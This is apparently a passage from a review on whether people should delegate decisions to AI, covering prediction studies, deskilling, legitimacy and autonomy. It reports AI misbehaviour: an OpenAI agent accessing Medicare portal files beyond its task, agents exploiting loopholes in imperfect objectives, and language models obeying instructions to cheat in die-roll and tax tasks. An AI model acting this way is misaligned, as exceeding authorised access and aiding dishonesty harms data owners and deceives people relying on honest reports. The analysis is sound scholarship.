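Evidence that formulas can outdo experts predates modern AI. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty comparisons between experts and simple statistical rules in predicting outcomes such as success in training and recovery from mental illness. In all but one, the rule did about as well as the experts or better. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1989), in *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment*, counted nearly a hundred comparisons, almost all with the same result.

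Meehl also described the standard exception. If a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, someone who knows the man has just broken his leg should overrule it. Dawes and colleagues warned that experts who are free to overrule a formula find too many such exceptions.

Decisions are harder to evaluate than predictions, because a decision often determines which outcomes anyone gets to see. If a judge jails a defendant before trial, nobody learns whether he would have come back to court. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) addressed this problem in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a study of bail in New York City. They trained an algorithm to predict from defendants' records who would fail to appear in court. Chance largely determines which judge hears a case, so lenient and strict judges see broadly similar defendants. The researchers therefore started with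 defendants released by lenient judges, because their outcomes were known. The algorithm picked more of them to jail until the jailing rate matched that of stricter judges, and its picks prevented more missed court appearances than the stricter judges' did.

In a wider simulation, the algorithm reduced crime, which in this study included missing court, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. These figures rely on estimates of how jailed defendants would have behaved, based on released defendants with similar records. But judges may have seen things the records leave out, such as a supportive family in the courtroom. Judges also made all the actual decisions, so the study doesn't show what would happen if a court delegated them to the algorithm.

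Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Sweden. In a Swedish trial of breast screening, an AI system scored each mammogram, decided whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious areas for them. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this procedure or the usual one (Hernström et al., 2025, *The Lancet Digital Health*). With AI, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and did 44% fewer readings. False alarms were about equally common, at 1.5% with AI and 1.4% without it. This is strong evidence that AI can safely decide how to allocate radiologists' time, but it isn't evidence for letting AI make diagnoses, because the radiologists still decided which women to call back.

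All of these studies measure success against a target that someone chose, which may be the wrong one. Detecting more cancers is a benefit only if treating them helps, and some tumours would never have caused harm. A judge may care about things other than missed court dates and new arrests. Kleinberg and colleagues tested some of these other concerns and found that the algorithm could reduce every category of crime they looked at, as well as racial disparities in jailing. Judges may still have concerns that they did not test.

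Tomašev and colleagues describe the same problem in AI agents, which can score well on an imperfect objective by exploiting its loopholes. In the delegation rule, the gap between the measured target and the right one is part of the bias $b$. Testing against the measured target treats that part as zero, so a high score doesn't show how large it is. For example, a system could predict repayment perfectly and still be wrong for a bank founded to back risky new businesses.

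### Consistency and its cost

One argument for delegating decisions to AI is consistency. People often decide the same case differently on different days, for reasons unrelated to the case. Similar cases should get similar decisions, and software that applies one rule gives the same answer to the same inputs. On this argument, people should delegate decisions where this variation does harm.

*Man versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) gives this argument some support. For each of 29 clinicians, Goldberg fitted a formula to the clinician's judgments about psychiatric patients, and the formula was usually more accurate than the clinician. It had no knowledge that the clinician lacked, so its advantage came from applying the clinician's own rule consistently.

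The premise that software treats like cases alike is less secure for language models than for formulas. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, point out that a language model's choices are sensitive to how someone words the decision. Two applicants with the same finances may get different answers because they described their finances differently.

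A consistent system also repeats its mistakes. Suppose loan officers each wrongly refuse 20% of good applicants, independently of one another, while an AI system wrongly refuses only 10%. A good applicant who tries three banks with human officers has a 0.8% chance of being refused by all three (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If all three banks use the same AI system, she gets the same answer each time, so the chance is 10%. The system makes half as many errors but refuses more than twelve times as many good applicants at all three banks. The numbers are invented, and officers' errors are never fully independent because they read the same files, but a comparison of average accuracy would miss this difference.

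Mistakes can also spread along a chain of AI agents that hand work to one another. Tomašev and colleagues warn that each agent may pass on a slightly misunderstood request without question, as long as the request breaks no explicit rule.

A uniform rule serves people with unusual preferences worst. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) models this with a loss of $(1-\rho)^2\theta^2$, where $\theta$ is the distance between a person's preferred choice and the average one, and $\rho$ is how far the AI adapts to her. If it adapts halfway, someone 2 units from the average loses 1, and someone 0.2 units away loses 0.01. People with unusual preferences are therefore less likely to delegate in the model, and a system that is worth using for most people can still be a mistake for some.

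### Freeing attention

A person has limited attention, and some of her decisions matter much more to her than others. If an AI system can make the minor ones tolerably well, she can spend the time she saves on improving the major ones. So she should delegate the minor decisions, even if she would make each of them slightly better herself.

Suppose the loan officer spends ten minutes on each of 120 small loans a week and two hours on each of ten large ones. If the system settles the small loans, he gains 20 hours and can spend four hours on each large loan. The bank benefits if this extra care is worth more than what it loses from any added errors on the small loans. Breast screening is a promising case because radiologists who do 44% fewer readings have more time for patients and difficult scans.

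However, the time saved may not be used to make better choices. The bank might give the officer twice as many large loans, or dismiss half its officers, and then each loan would get no more attention than before. A person who hands her own shopping to an AI agent can decide how to use the hour she saves, though she may spend it on other routine tasks, such as email.

Supervision also takes time. If the officer needs five hours a week to check the system's small loans, each large loan gets three and a half hours instead of four. Tomašev and colleagues compare this to the limit on how many workers one manager can direct, and call for research on how many AI agents an expert can oversee without tiring or missing errors. Nobody can say how much attention delegation would free in a given job until that number is known.

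### Decisions people could not otherwise get

One argument for delegating to AI is that sometimes the alternative is no decision at all, because a person may be absent, unable to act or too poor to hire an expert. According to this argument, she should be able to use an AI system if it would serve her better than going without, even if a good human expert would do better. For example, a driverless taxi can carry someone who cannot drive.

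Han and colleagues describe another argument, from participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on public spending. In simulations, researchers replaced absent voters with artificial delegates trained on those voters' past votes. Influence became more equal, minorities got what they wanted more often, and the results matched those under full turnout. But a delegate trained on past votes can't account for a voter's later change of mind.

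Herrmann and colleagues describe such systems as having greater reach than the people they serve, because they have options those people lack. An agent with greater reach also faces different problems. For example, a user who would never have negotiated with a large company may have an AI agent that enters a high-stakes negotiation with the company's agent. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that she has to compare the decisions she would face alone with those the agent would face for her. Even an agent that makes every decision better than she would can leave her worse off if it faces worse problems.

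People also disagree about what to compare an AI system with. An AI adviser may be better than nothing for a village without a bank branch. But if the bank closed the branch because it could offer the AI adviser, the right comparison is with the branch.

### Delegation and cooperation

All four arguments concern one person at a time, but delegation also changes how people treat each other. Han and colleagues review models and experiments on this effect. Much of the evidence comes from the collective-risk dilemma, a game in which a group must reach a shared target or risk a loss, and each player would prefer that the others contribute.

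Groups reached the target significantly more often when players chose a ready-made agent or programmed one to play for them. In other experiments, people bargained more fairly through a programmed agent than in person. Han and colleagues suggest that delegating commits people to a plan, so they can't abandon it in anger when someone else contributes too little. Even when players could revise their agent's program, they kept aiming for the target, and a bad first round affected them less than it affected people playing for themselves.

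An evolutionary model, in which more successful strategies spread through a population, offers a tentative explanation. Delegation's success in the model depends on the mix of players who contribute a fair share, make up for others' shortfalls, or copy others. When players could delegate or play for themselves, choosing a ready-made agent did best in the long run.

The same experiments produced very unequal gains, and most participants said afterwards they would rather play for themselves. Han and colleagues think the inequality may explain that preference. If so, people may refuse to delegate in the risky situations where delegation would help their group most.

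Cooperation can also fall when people deal with somebody else's agent. In several experiments, people cooperated less with artificial agents than with other people, and some participants exploited the agents. Han and colleagues warn that if rules require AI systems to cooperate with every user, exploiting those systems may become normal.

Delegation also made dishonesty more likely in experiments by Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), which the review discusses. People preferred agents that let them cheat without giving an explicit order. Han and colleagues expect dishonest behaviour to grow as more people use AI agents, because developers currently design these systems to please users, and the systems tend to comply with dishonest requests.

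## What are the arguments against delegating decisions to AI?

Several arguments against delegating decisions to AI apply even if the system decides well. A person who delegates may lose the skill to decide for herself, let the system do things she would be ashamed to do, or give up an activity she values. People affected by a decision may reject it because no human made it, even if it is accurate. An AI agent may also do more than anyone authorised.

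### Loss of skill

People keep many skills only by using them. Someone who delegates a task to an AI system stops practising it, so she gets worse at doing it herself, and probably also at noticing when the system is wrong.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark possible growths on the video. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) studied four Polish centres that had started using such software in some examinations but not in others. It compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000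 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the software arrived and in 22.4% afterwards, a fall of about a fifth.

The study was observational, so other changes between the two periods, such as in workload or patient mix, could explain some of the fall. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, treats evidence from single before-and-after studies like this one as a signal to investigate further.

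*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such loss in Norway. The study followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had the software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients in the first phase and 27.2% in the last. The seven less experienced doctors went from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software, then to 36.3% without it, which was not significantly different from their initial rate.

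Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI in their other examinations, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so the loss may fade once a doctor works without AI again. The Polish fall corresponds to an odds ratio of about 0.73. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.76 to 1.12, which is evidence against a lasting loss of that size but doesn't rule out a smaller one. The comparison is rough because the two studies counted different growths. The software also made no significant difference to the experienced Norwegian doctors while they had it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose anything.

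Learners, by contrast, risk never acquiring the skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two short tasks using a Python library that was new to them. Half could use an AI chat assistant able to write the full solution, while the others worked without AI. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on the library's concepts and on reading and debugging code. The programmers with AI scored about 50% and the others about 65%, according to The Decoder's *AI coding tools hurt learning unless you ask why, Anthropic study finds*. Shen and Tamkin report a difference of 17%, or two grade points (p = .010). The group with AI was not significantly faster on average.

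They also watched recordings of every session and found six ways of using the assistant, with very different results.

| How the programmer used the assistant | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began by asking questions, then handed over more and more | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors, again and again | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 22 min | 65% |
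| Asked for code together with explanations | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions until they understood it | 24 min | 86% |

Programmers who had the assistant write code and then questioned it about the code took only four and a half minutes longer than those who had it write everything, and scored more than twice as high on the quiz. But the 26 people were spread over six patterns of working, so there were only a few in each. They also chose how to work, so the more curious or capable programmers may have asked more questions. The quiz came straight after at most 35 minutes of work, so it doesn't measure what they would know after a year on the job.

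AI agents that edit code directly may leave people with even less understanding of their own work. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students built a small web game. Some used an agent that edited their code, while the others used a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The students with the agent finished faster and more accurately but scored much lower on questions about their own code. When everyone then had to add features without the agent, the students who had used it did little better than the rest, although they started with better code. They still preferred the agent because it was quick and easy. The students didn't know they would be tested, and a programmer who expected to maintain the code might have read it more carefully.

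None of this shows that AI is making whole professions less skilled. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why that is hard to find out. Experiments can measure what people learn, but only in small groups. AI companies' records cover huge numbers of people, but they show what people produce with AI, not what they could do without it.

### When a skill is worth losing

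The usual reply is that some skills are worth losing. Few people regret that accountants no longer add long columns of figures by hand. Shen and Tamkin partly agree. They expect details such as remembering syntax to matter less as AI tools spread, and they left code writing out of their quiz. The quiz tested the skills a person needs to supervise AI-written code, such as spotting an error and finding its cause.

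It is sensible to distinguish skills that are safe to lose from skills that aren't, but this may be hard in practice. A radiologist who no longer reads ordinary scans may lose her sense of what they look like, which she needs to notice a strange one. Whether a skill is safe to lose also depends on how often the system is unavailable and how much harm a person could do without it, since an accountant can wait a few hours for crashed software to be fixed and a surgeon can't.

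Loss of skill can also make a bad decision to delegate look good later. In the earlier example, the loan officer should keep the decision because his average squared error is 0.03 and the AI system's is 0.04 (all figures here are invented). Suppose the bank uses the system anyway, and after two years without practice the officer's error rises to 0.05. By the same rule, the bank should now use the system, even though the system has not improved. A bank that compares only their current errors will miss that delegation made the officer worse.

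People can delegate and still learn, but this takes effort, and people often use AI to avoid effort. In *Agentivism*, Yan and Gašević (2026) argue that a learner must choose what to delegate, check the output, and rework it until she can explain and use it with less help. Shen and Tamkin's results fit this account.

### Moral distance

A person who would not tell a lie may let an AI system tell it for her, especially if she never has to put the lie into words. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* with a die-roll task used in hundreds of studies. A participant sees a die roll, reports a number, and earns one US cent for each point she reports. Reporting a 6 after rolling a 2 earns her four cents more than telling the truth.

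In the first study, 597 Americans each had ten rolls to report. Some reported the rolls themselves, and the others had a simple program report for them. The researchers varied how these participants instructed the program.

| How the participant reported or gave instructions | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls in person | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each number, such as "if 2, report 6" | about 75% |
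| Chose a set of example reports to train the program | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

People cheated most when they could ask the program for profit and let it work out how to lie. Even those who had to spell out the false reports cheated more than people who reported for themselves, which Köbis and colleagues had not expected. In a second study, participants could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their rates of honesty were nearly the same as in the first study.

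The result for the dial may exaggerate the effect. Only one of the dial's seven settings, full accuracy, counted as honest, so people who chose at random would have counted as honest about 14% of the time. The main findings also held when the researchers compared the reported numbers instead of sorting people into categories, but careless choices on the dial would have raised those numbers too.

Another study had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language for both human and AI agents. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and there was no clear evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans. When the instruction was to cheat as much as possible, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet obeyed 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 79% of the time. Many human agents instead reported honestly, even though obeying would have earned them more. In this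 task and a similar one about declaring income for tax, human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of such instructions.

Warnings helped, but a general reminder about fairness and integrity had little effect on most of the models. The most effective warning was placed at the end of the user's instructions and said that the model was not permitted to misreport the rolls. A company can't easily write such a ban for every kind of cheating its users might think of. These models are now old, and current ones may refuse more often.

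The studies used small stakes and involved nobody the participants knew. Moral distance is also a problem when people delegate to other people. In an experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, described in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, people who could choose an agent to share out money for them tended to choose agents who gave the least away. Delegation also does not always make people behave worse. In the collective-risk experiments described earlier, groups playing through artificial agents cooperated more. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, participants who could secretly hand decisions to a language model did so about 41% of the time, and payoffs were no lower than among people who knew they faced a human.

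This evidence is a stronger argument against vague instructions than against delegation itself. Köbis and colleagues similarly want designers to avoid controls that let users claim they didn't know what the machine would do, and want people to keep the option of doing the task themselves.

### Activities worth doing for oneself

After both doing the task and delegating it, 74% of participants in the later studies said they would rather do it themselves next time, including most of those who had cheated. Few people would roll a die ten times for pleasure, so participants may have just found delegating a nuisance. But people often want to do things themselves for reasons unrelated to the quality of the result.

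Games show most clearly that delegating an activity can defeat its purpose. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer wants the ball in the hole, but if a robot carried it there, she would no longer be playing golf. People still play chess even though computers have beaten the best human players since the 1990s.

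Some decisions matter partly because of who makes them. In *The Significance of Choice* (1988), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon gives the example of an anniversary present for his wife. She could probably choose something she liked better, but he wants to choose it himself because the present is meant to express his feelings. Having an AI system choose it would not serve that purpose, even if the system knew her tastes perfectly.

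At work it is harder to tell which activities people value in this way. *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) surveyed software developers about 26 aspects of programming with and without AI. With AI, developers gave lower ratings to entering deep focus (by 1.23 points) and to their control over the code's design (by 1.17), and said they more often lost track of what their code was supposed to do. Their ratings for writing original code and solving hard problems independently hardly changed. Many people enjoy the deep focus of programming, so the survey suggests that some developers lose something they value. But the ratings are self-reported, and people may prefer an AI tool despite such a loss. The students who used Balepur and colleagues' agent preferred it even though they felt they understood less.

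Delegation is easier to defend when people choose for themselves what to delegate. Most decisions, unlike choosing an anniversary present, don't need a personal touch. A person can live a full life without choosing her own spam filter settings, and delegating chores gives her more time for chess. This defense is weaker for an employee whose manager gives the interesting design decisions to an AI agent and leaves her to check the results.

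### Legitimacy

Public decisions raise a further problem, because people are not always obliged to accept a decision just because it is accurate. The philosopher John Danaher (2016) develops this argument in *The Threat of Algocracy*. He uses "algocracy" to mean a system of government in which algorithms collect and process the information behind decisions, and so constrain or even make those decisions.

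Premise 1: Public decisions are legitimate only if people can take part in the procedure that produces them and can understand it.

Premise 2: Growing reliance on algorithms leaves less room for people to take part and to understand.

Conclusion: Growing reliance on algorithms threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher builds on the philosopher David Estlund's case against rule by experts. Even if some people know better than the rest what the government should do, that doesn't give them the right to rule, since others can reasonably refuse to accept their authority. Danaher thinks the same applies to algorithms that make better decisions than people. He is also pessimistic about solutions, because refusing to use algorithms would mean giving up those better decisions, and human reviewers may be unable to follow the systems they review.

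Governments often respond by promising that a human will decide. Services Australia, which runs Australia's public health insurance and welfare payments, says in its *Automation and Artificial Intelligence Transparency Statement* that humans make the final decision or take the final action even where AI assists. European law goes further and gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects.

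The legal scholar Aziz Huq doubts that there should be a general right to a human decision. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), he considers four possible grounds for one: that human decisions are more accurate, that people have an interest in being heard and given reasons, that machine decisions by the state are too poorly reasoned or too little tailored to the individual, and that machine decisions harm third parties. He concludes that none of these justifies a general right, noting that human officials can also be inaccurate and hard to question. In most cases, he thinks, people would be better served by a right to a "well-calibrated" machine decision, from a system that its owners have designed and tested to be accurate while respecting fair procedure, privacy and equality.

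Huq's argument is a strong reply to the view that a human signature makes a decision fair. If a benefits officer approves whatever the system recommends, the claimant gets no better reason for the decision than if the system had made it alone. The argument is a weaker reply to Danaher, because a system could meet Huq's standard and still be impossible for the public to understand. The dispute then depends on whether the first premise is true. Most people don't understand how a central bank sets interest rates, and they accept its decisions partly because other experts can check them and parliament can change the bank's mandate. If that is enough for legitimacy, algorithms could also be legitimate, provided that outsiders can examine them and elected politicians can replace them. Danaher's argument is strongest where not even experts can explain the system's decisions.

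### Agents that exceed their authority

In September 2026, Australian prime minister Anthony Albanese said an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending had gained unauthorised access in June to files on a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI said its models "took actions we did not intend" and that it had found no evidence of access to patient records, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

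Most reasoning about delegation assumes that a delegate has only the powers someone gave it. In the economists' models, the manager allows a set of actions and the system picks one. But a bank that caps the system's loans at £74,000 can ignore the possibility of a £90,000 loan only if the system can't exceed the cap or never tries to.

The Medicare case violates this assumption in two ways. The agent acted outside its task, and whoever gave it the task had no authority to permit what it did. A researcher can't authorise an agent to open files she has no right to open, so the agent's access was not a power she had passed to it.

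The usual calculation of when to delegate also omits this risk. In the earlier example, letting the system decide instead of taking its advice cut the manager's average loss by 0.083 per loan. If one serious breach cost the bank 830 on the same scale, it would cancel the gain on 10,000 loans. The bank would then do better to keep the decision whenever the chance of a breach exceeded one in 10,000 per loan, despite the smaller loan losses from delegating. The figure of 830 is invented, and the hard part in practice is estimating the chance of something that has rarely happened.

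One reply is that people exceed their authority too, and firms still employ them. Firms control employees with locks, audits and the threat of punishment, and they can control AI agents with technical barriers and monitoring. OpenAI has described new internal measures of this kind, as White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*. But an agent has no career to lose, so punishment has to fall on a person or a company. A review for the Australian government has proposed a crime of "failure to prevent", according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*, a Romanian report that draws on the BBC. It would apply to companies that develop a model that engages in harmful activities, if they don't take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Such a law could make companies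 more careful, but a user would still have to judge whether an agent will stay within its instructions.

### Which arguments need the zero-sum model

The argument from legitimacy depends most on a trade-off between people and machines. A right to a human decision requires that a person have the final say, and if a machine has the final say on a benefit claim, no official does. Danaher's second premise is a weaker claim of the same kind, that more use of algorithms leaves people less able to take part in decisions and understand them. This could be false of a system that explained its reasons better than the officials it replaced. Huq's objection would apply either way, because he questions whether the human decision is worth having.

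The argument that some activities are worth doing for oneself assumes a trade-off between human and AI agency only within a single activity. If the value of choosing a present lies in choosing it oneself, a person who lets a machine choose it loses that value. She may still have as much agency as before over everything else, or more if she makes good use of the time she saves.

Loss of skill doesn't depend on a fixed total, and it is evidence against one. When a doctor gets worse at finding adenomas, the software doesn't get better, so $H$ falls, $M$ stays the same, and the total $T$ falls. There is still a local trade-off, because a doctor can't practise spotting a growth that the software has already marked. But Shen and Tamkin's table suggests that how people use AI matters as well as how much work it does.

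Moral distance can also arise without a transfer of agency. The participants who set the dial to profit kept control of the goal and got the money they asked for. They were less honest than people who did their own reporting, but this loss of honesty produced no matching gain in the program.

If the zero-sum model says that a machine can gain only what its user gives up, agents that exceed their authority are a counterexample. When the agent opened the Australian government's files, the person who had delegated the research to it lost no access of her own. The government did lose exclusive control over the files, but it had delegated nothing to the agent.

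## Does a person who delegates a decision give up autonomy?

Prunkl argues that a person doesn't give up autonomy merely by delegating a decision, even though she no longer makes it herself. If Prunkl is right, the strong version of the zero-sum model fails for autonomy, because a machine can operate with less supervision without anyone becoming less autonomous.

### Sarah's shopping

Prunkl holds that human autonomy requires both authenticity and agency, where agency means having real options and being able to act on them. If increasing a system's autonomy necessarily reduced human autonomy, it would have to damage authenticity or agency, so she checks each.

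AI systems can damage authenticity by showing people personalised content that manipulates them. They can also support it, for example by helping a doctor overcome her biases. Prunkl argues that the effect depends on how people design and use the system, not on how much it does unsupervised. A recommendation program can manipulate its users even if engineers watch it all day.

Prunkl illustrates agency with an example that doesn't involve AI. Sarah is busy and asks her friend John to do her grocery shopping. She tells him to choose, and he buys what he likes or what he thinks she would like. Sarah no longer decides what to buy, but nobody forced her to ask John and nobody forces her to eat what he bought, so Prunkl concludes that Sarah has not given up her autonomy. Delegation does not reduce autonomy as long as it is voluntary and rests on informed consent. Prunkl thinks this applies almost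 unchanged to AI, so Sarah would lose no more autonomy by asking a shopping program.

One example is enough to refute the claim that the trade-off is inherent, but it doesn't show that delegation is always harmless, and Prunkl doesn't claim that it is. She mentions automated loan decisions that close off options and recommendation algorithms that keep people on social media longer than they would approve of on reflection. She accepts that the risks to agency may become more pressing as people use more AI. She denies only that the systems' autonomous operation is what causes this damage.

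That denial may be slightly too strong. Prunkl lists the unpredictability of some AI systems among the sources of risk, and an unpredictable system is more dangerous when nobody supervises it. If a shopping program occasionally tries to order forty kilos of rice, Sarah can stop it as long as each order needs her approval. Lack of supervision can therefore be one cause of harm among several. The trade-off still isn't inherent, because a predictable program, or one whose mistakes are easy to undo, wouldn't pose the same risk.

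### Choosing what to delegate

Under Floridi and Cowls's "decide-to-delegate" principle, people should be free to choose which decisions they delegate to AI and should be able to take those decisions back. A pilot who can switch off the autopilot and fly the aircraft herself meets both conditions. So does Sarah. She chose to let John pick the groceries, and she still controls who makes that choice because she can do her own shopping next week.

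Prunkl points out that the principle doesn't specify which humans should do the choosing. It could mean users, operators, citizens or everyone, and what it requires is very different in each case. If it means the bank's managers, the bank need only let them switch off the system that scores loan applications. If it means the loan officers, each must be able to set a score aside. If it means the applicants, the woman who wants to open a bakery should be able to have a person assess her instead. If it means citizens, parliament should be able to decide whether banks may use such systems at all.

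Sarah both delegates the decision and eats the food, so her example doesn't show this problem. In the loan case, the bank delegates the decision and the applicant lives with the result. Prunkl's point about voluntary delegation therefore applies to the bank's managers but not to the applicant, who delegated nothing.

### Autonomy without independence

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin argued that autonomy depends on a person's control over how she lives, not on how many decisions she makes. In *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), he defines it as a higher-order capacity. A person has first-order preferences, such as a desire to smoke, and higher-order preferences about them, such as a wish not to want cigarettes. She is autonomous if she can reflect critically on her first-order preferences and accept them or try to change them in light of her higher-order ones. Dworkin also requires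 that nobody subvert this reflection, for example through manipulation.

On this view, delegating can be a way of exercising autonomy. Dworkin's example is Odysseus, who orders his sailors to tie him to the mast and ignore any later order to release him, so that the Sirens can't lure him to his death. Odysseus gives up control for a while to get what he wants on reflection. He would fail Floridi and Cowls's test because he can't take the decision back while the Sirens are singing. Dworkin's view therefore permits more delegation than theirs. Dworkin also thinks autonomy is a feature of how a person lives over long periods, so a single shopping trip could hardly add to or reduce it.

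*Relational Autonomy* (2000), a collection of essays edited by the philosophers Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar, offers another reason to separate autonomy from independence. On the relational account, people develop their values and their confidence in their own judgment through relationships, and they depend on others all their lives, so dependence is not in itself a loss of autonomy. Prunkl agrees, and adds that people already depend on fire and electricity as well as on each other. If autonomy meant independence, hardly anyone would have it. She thinks the right question is whether a dependence is legitimate and morally defensible.

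Treating independence as the goal can do harm. *Design for Human Autonomy* (Van de Poel, Abou Eddahab-Burke and colleagues, 2025) cites the argument that many technologies for disabled people aim to make them live as much like non-disabled people as possible. This can impose a standard of normality on people who have developed their own ways of doing things.

But relationships can also reduce autonomy. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021), in *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, treat respect from others and self-respect as parts of autonomy. Someone who often hears that she is incapable of deciding for herself may come to believe it. They also argue that AI systems are not moral agents and so can't literally respect or disrespect anyone, which leaves the duty to respect users with the people who design and use them. If they are right, John can treat Sarah as a person whose wishes count,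 and a shopping program can't. Sarah could use the program and still get respect from her friends, but someone who took all her problems to a program and none to other people would be worse off.

### When refusing is costly

Sarah could easily have done without John's help, but many people would suffer if they refused to delegate, so their consent may not be genuine.

Prunkl considers a version of the example in which Sarah can't find the time to shop and has no choice but to ask John. Prunkl answers that needing help is a normal part of life. One can add that Sarah's lack of time had already limited her options before she spoke to John, and that asking him gets her dinner without limiting them further.

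Delegation is harder to defend when other people penalize refusal. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) describes NarxCare, a system that uses a patient's history of medication purchases to predict whether she is addicted to opioids. The history can include painkillers she bought for a pet, which the system can't distinguish from her own. The doctor formally has the final say on what to prescribe, but doctors who prescribe more than the system advises count as overprescribers and risk losing their licence or even being prosecuted.

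Prunkl can accept all of this, because her argument covers only voluntary delegation. The case even supports her view that system autonomy does not cause the damage. NarxCare has little autonomy, since it gives advice and a doctor writes the prescription. The doctors lost their discretion because people attached penalties to ignoring the advice. If the authorities removed the penalties, the doctors would regain their discretion without any change in the system's autonomy.

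However, this reply makes Prunkl's argument apply to fewer cases. An employee whose manager tells her to use an AI system has not chosen to delegate as Sarah did, and neither has a tenant whose landlord accepts applications only through a chatbot. Prunkl doesn't specify how much a person can stand to lose by refusing before their consent stops counting. Without such a limit, it is hard to know how much everyday delegation resembles Sarah's.

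### When small delegations add up

Suppose that instead of one errand, Sarah delegates twenty household tasks, one at a time, each of which would take her two hours a week. She gradually fills the free time with paid work, until she has only six spare hours a week. (The numbers are invented.) She can still take back any one task, so each delegation is reversible on its own. But she has time to take back only three, and the other seventeen stay delegated even if she wants them back. She has lost the ability to run her own household, though she never decided to give it up.

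Even if she has the time, she may have forgotten how to do some of the tasks, or the shops may have closed their counters because everyone else orders through a program. Prunkl warns in *Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence* (2023) that people may lose the competence to make decisions if they routinely outsource more and more tasks.

One reply is that being unable to go back often doesn't matter. Hardly anyone could return to living without electricity, and few people feel less autonomous because of it. This comparison works well for services that carry out a person's choices, but less well for those that make choices for her, such as which insurance to buy or which friends to invite to dinner.

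Dworkin's view suggests a better reply, which is that Sarah remains autonomous if she can still reflect on the whole arrangement and, if she rejects it, change it, for example by hiring a housekeeper or cutting her working hours. Odysseus also gave up the power to reverse a decision, but he did so knowingly and for a short time, whereas Sarah drifted into her position.

The objection therefore succeeds against a rule that checks each delegation separately. People who want to follow the decide-to-delegate principle also need to review all their delegations together from time to time. It doesn't show that delegation inherently costs autonomy, since the outcome depends on how much time, skill and choice a person has left. (Whole societies could also lose influence in this way, but no individual could reverse that by changing her own habits.)

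### Autonomy within a skill

A doctor can be free to live as she likes while losing the ability to make up her own mind about a diagnosis. Buijsman and colleagues call this ability domain-specific autonomy, the capacity for self-governed action within a particular area of skill. It requires competence in that area and values about the work that are authentically one's own.

They argue that AI can reduce competence even before any skill fades, because most AI systems give no sign that they are failing. A radiologist who sees that a patient isn't holding his breath during an MRI scan knows the image will be unreliable. A system that classifies the image usually gives no similar warning when the image is unlike those it learned from, so she can't tell when to trust it. If she also loses practice, as some of the doctors in the colonoscopy studies may have, she gets worse at checking its output.

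A person's values can change without her noticing. Buijsman and colleagues argue that such a change can be authentic only if she is able to become aware of it, since otherwise she can't judge whether it fits who she is. They cite an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues (2023) in which people wrote posts about whether social media is good for society. Some had help from a language model that favoured one side. These writers were more likely to argue for that side, and to take it when the researchers later asked for their own opinion. Only 10% noticed the bias when it matched their existing opinion, and only 30% when it contradicted that opinion.

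This is a problem for Prunkl's condition of informed consent, because nobody can consent to an influence she doesn't know about. The experiment is weaker evidence about lasting changes in values, because a shift in opinion about social media after one writing session may be gone a week later. Buijsman and colleagues expect such shifts to accumulate over repeated use, but they present this as a hypothesis.

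They also accept that many losses of domain-specific autonomy are harmless. In their view, losing control over one's decisions or values is much worse than losing the ability to code or do mental arithmetic.

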